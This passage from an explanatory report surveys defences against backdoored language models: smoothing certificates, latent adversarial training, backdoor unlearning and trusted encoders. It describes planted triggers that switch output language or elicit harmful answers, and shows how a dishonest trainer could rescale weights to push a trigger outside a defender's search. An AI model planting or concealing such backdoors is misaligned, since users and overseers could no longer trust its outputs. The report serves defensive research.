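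The certificate requires the top class's share, after an allowance for sampling error, to exceed one half by at least 1 − ω^n, where n is the number of words in the trigger and ω is the probability of altering each of them. If all 20 models agree, the share is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence, so ω^n must be at least 0.64. For a seven-word trigger in a 20-word sentence, ω must then be at least 0.94. Altering 94% of the words in every sentence would destroy its meaning, so the method depends on concentrating the changes where the trigger is.

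The table compares it with TextGuard, an earlier certified defence that divides the words of each text among several models. The results are percentages, measured against the strongest of three attacks.

| Model and texts | Correct without trigger | Trigger success | Trigger success with TextGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, film reviews | 82.4 | 45.1 | 52.6 |
| BERT-base, news topics | 79.8 | 37.0 | 46.0 |
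| LLaMA3-8B, film reviews | 89.8 | 26.8 | 30.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, news topics | 89.2 | 23.7 | 29.8 |

The trigger still works about a quarter of the time even on LLaMA3-8B, which has eight billion parameters compared with BERT-base's 110 million.

The certified figures are harder to interpret. He and colleagues report that the average certificate for film reviews covers changes to 34.9% of the words, and the largest covers 48.6%. They also report a certified accuracy of 53.8% when an attacker may change 50% of the words. These figures cannot both be true under the same definition, because no review has a certificate that covers 50%. The results for news topics conflict in the same way, with a largest certificate of 42.4% and a certified accuracy of 51.3% when 50% of the words may change.

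The guarantee also depends on assumptions that a buyer cannot easily check. The most important is that the smoothed model gives the same answers on clean inputs as an unpoisoned model. The other three, which concern training, are that limiting the weights rarely affects the updates, that the noise hardly changes the average gradient, and that adding noise to the finished weights has about the same effect as training on noisy data. The formula also requires the search to have found the trigger. The search relies on the suspect model's own responses, and if the trigger is a topic spread over a whole letter, editing any single passage may not change the answer. Random deletion covers fewer edits, but its certificate needs none of these assumptions.

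### Smoothness inside the model

Sheshadri and colleagues look for a more meaningful distance inside the network. A language model converts a prompt into activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Different wordings of the same idea may produce similar activations, so a model that stays well behaved under small changes to its activations might resist triggers that nobody has found. Their method, targeted latent adversarial training, repeats these steps:

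1. Take a prompt with a good answer and a bad one.
2. Search for the change to the prompt's activations, within an l2 limit in each of four layers, that makes the bad answer most likely.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model prefers the good answer despite that change.

The defender has to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, but not what sets it off. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret keyword. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. For one keyword, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary training on preferred answers, and 2.7 when that training included the changes to activations. Scores on a general knowledge test were less than one percentage point lower than after ordinary training.

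The trigger still had some effect, since the same repaired model scored 4.3 without the keyword. For another keyword, the repaired model scored 3.9 without it and 0.0 with it. All five triggers were fixed strings rather than dates or topics, and all the models had fewer than ten billion parameters, which limits the support for Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem. The method also gives no certificate, because the search in step 2 may miss the worst change.

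Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found another way in which removing known behaviour can affect unknown triggers. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, they planted backdoors in six language models with one to eight billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words that made the model switch to French or German, write in capitals or lower case, describe something positive or negative, or produce a fixed sentence. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured the effect on the others.

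In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that controlled capital letters also suppressed the French one. Further training on clean text alone had no such effect. Removing the other kinds of backdoor barely affected those that produced a fixed sentence. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also suppresses another when the repairs for the two change the activations in similar ways. They propose that a developer could plant backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. However, the developer could not know in advance whether this would suppress the attacker's kind of backdoor.

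These triggers were not semantic either. A topic trigger may be harder to remove because the model also needs its representation of the topic for legitimate tasks. Bouger and colleagues cite a related finding that the language-switching triggers in one family of models act largely through the same components that normally determine the output language. Disabling those components to remove the backdoor would also damage the model's normal control of its output language.

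### Who supplies the distance

A distance based on activations comes from the model under suspicion, so a dishonest trainer can manipulate it. Suppose the trigger raises one activation from 0 to 5. A search for harmful changes of size up to 6 covers that effect. But the trainer can rescale the weights, as with channel scores, to make this activation 1,000 times as large without changing the model's answers. The trigger then changes it by 5,000, far outside the search range. A certificate on the later layers has the same weakness, because the trainer's own earlier layers determine which inputs count as close.

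The defender could instead take the distance from a separate encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers and that someone else trained. A smoothing certificate would then work as follows:

1. The trusted encoder turns the customer's letter into a list of numbers.
2. The bank adds Gaussian noise to the list many times.
3. A trusted decoder turns each noisy list back into text.
4. The suspect model classifies these texts, and the most common answer wins.

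The decoder and the suspect model together count as the base model, so the certificate covers every letter whose encoding lies within a certain distance of the original's. The suspect model never receives the customer's exact words and has no control over the distance. The arrangement reduces accuracy, since the decoder may lose details such as names and amounts. None of the studies described here tests it against a planted semantic trigger.

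A trusted encoder helps most when the trigger changes the wording but not the meaning, as a trigger based on writing style does. It may place formal and informal versions of the same letter close together, even though most of their words differ. It helps less with a topic trigger, because encoders generally place texts on different subjects far apart. A letter about bees may therefore be far from one that makes the same request without mentioning them. Edit distance, by contrast, treats a short mention of bees as a small change.

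The bank needs a distance that depends on income but not on beekeeping. Beekeeping is irrelevant to whether the customer can repay, but it would matter for a model that sorts letters by industry, so the right distance depends on the task. Tramèr and colleagues' result for images also applies here, because a distance that always agreed with the correct decisions would itself amount to a perfect classifier.

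The encoder also needs to be independent of the suspect model in practice. If both were trained on text from the same web pages, the encoder may have learned the same accidental shortcuts.

For a narrow task, the bank can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the purchased classifier only a few facts. A trusted program could extract the income, existing debt and requested amount from each letter and pass on only those three numbers. Two letters with the same numbers would then always get the same answer, whatever else they mention. The bank still has to limit triggers in the numbers, which it can do with a Lipschitz bound or a monotonicity constraint. This approach works only if the bank can list in advance everything that should affect the decision.

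### What certificates exist for large language models

The eight-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues tested is small by the standards of 2026, and its certificates rest on the assumptions described above. *CluCERT* (2025) proposes smoothing certificates for large language models. These cover changes to a filtered version of the prompt, and the filter is meant to keep the core meaning. A buyer who relies on them has to know how a change in the original prompt affects the filtered text. If a trigger phrase changes what the filter keeps, adding a few words to the prompt could change more than a few words of the filtered text.

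*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses Gaussian noise to certify the answers of models that take both images and text, and reports tests against attacks that try to bypass their safety training. Because the usual number of runs is impractical for slow models, the paper also studies how the radius and accuracy change with fewer runs.

Certificates for random deletion need less computation, about 5,000 runs per text in the *AdaptDel* experiments. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes faster approximate certificates for inserted words. Their guarantee is marginal, which normally means that it holds on average over inputs. This gives weaker protection against an attacker, who can choose an atypical input.

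All of these methods certify a choice among a limited number of classes, whereas a language model usually writes free text. A defender can sort the answers into classes, for example by using a separate program to check whether generated code is secure. But deleting 90% of the words in a prompt would usually leave no usable description of the requested program.

A certificate for the most common answer also doesn't limit how often the model gives a bad one. With CrowdStrike's trigger phrase, for example, a majority vote could remain "secure" while the share of vulnerable code rose. Random deletion limits that share only loosely. If a service randomly deleted 90% of the words in each prompt and returned one answer, it would delete all three words of an inserted phrase 72.9% of the time. In the other 27.1% of cases, at least one word would remain and could have any effect, so the phrase "based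 in Tibet" could raise the share of vulnerable answers by up to 27 percentage points.
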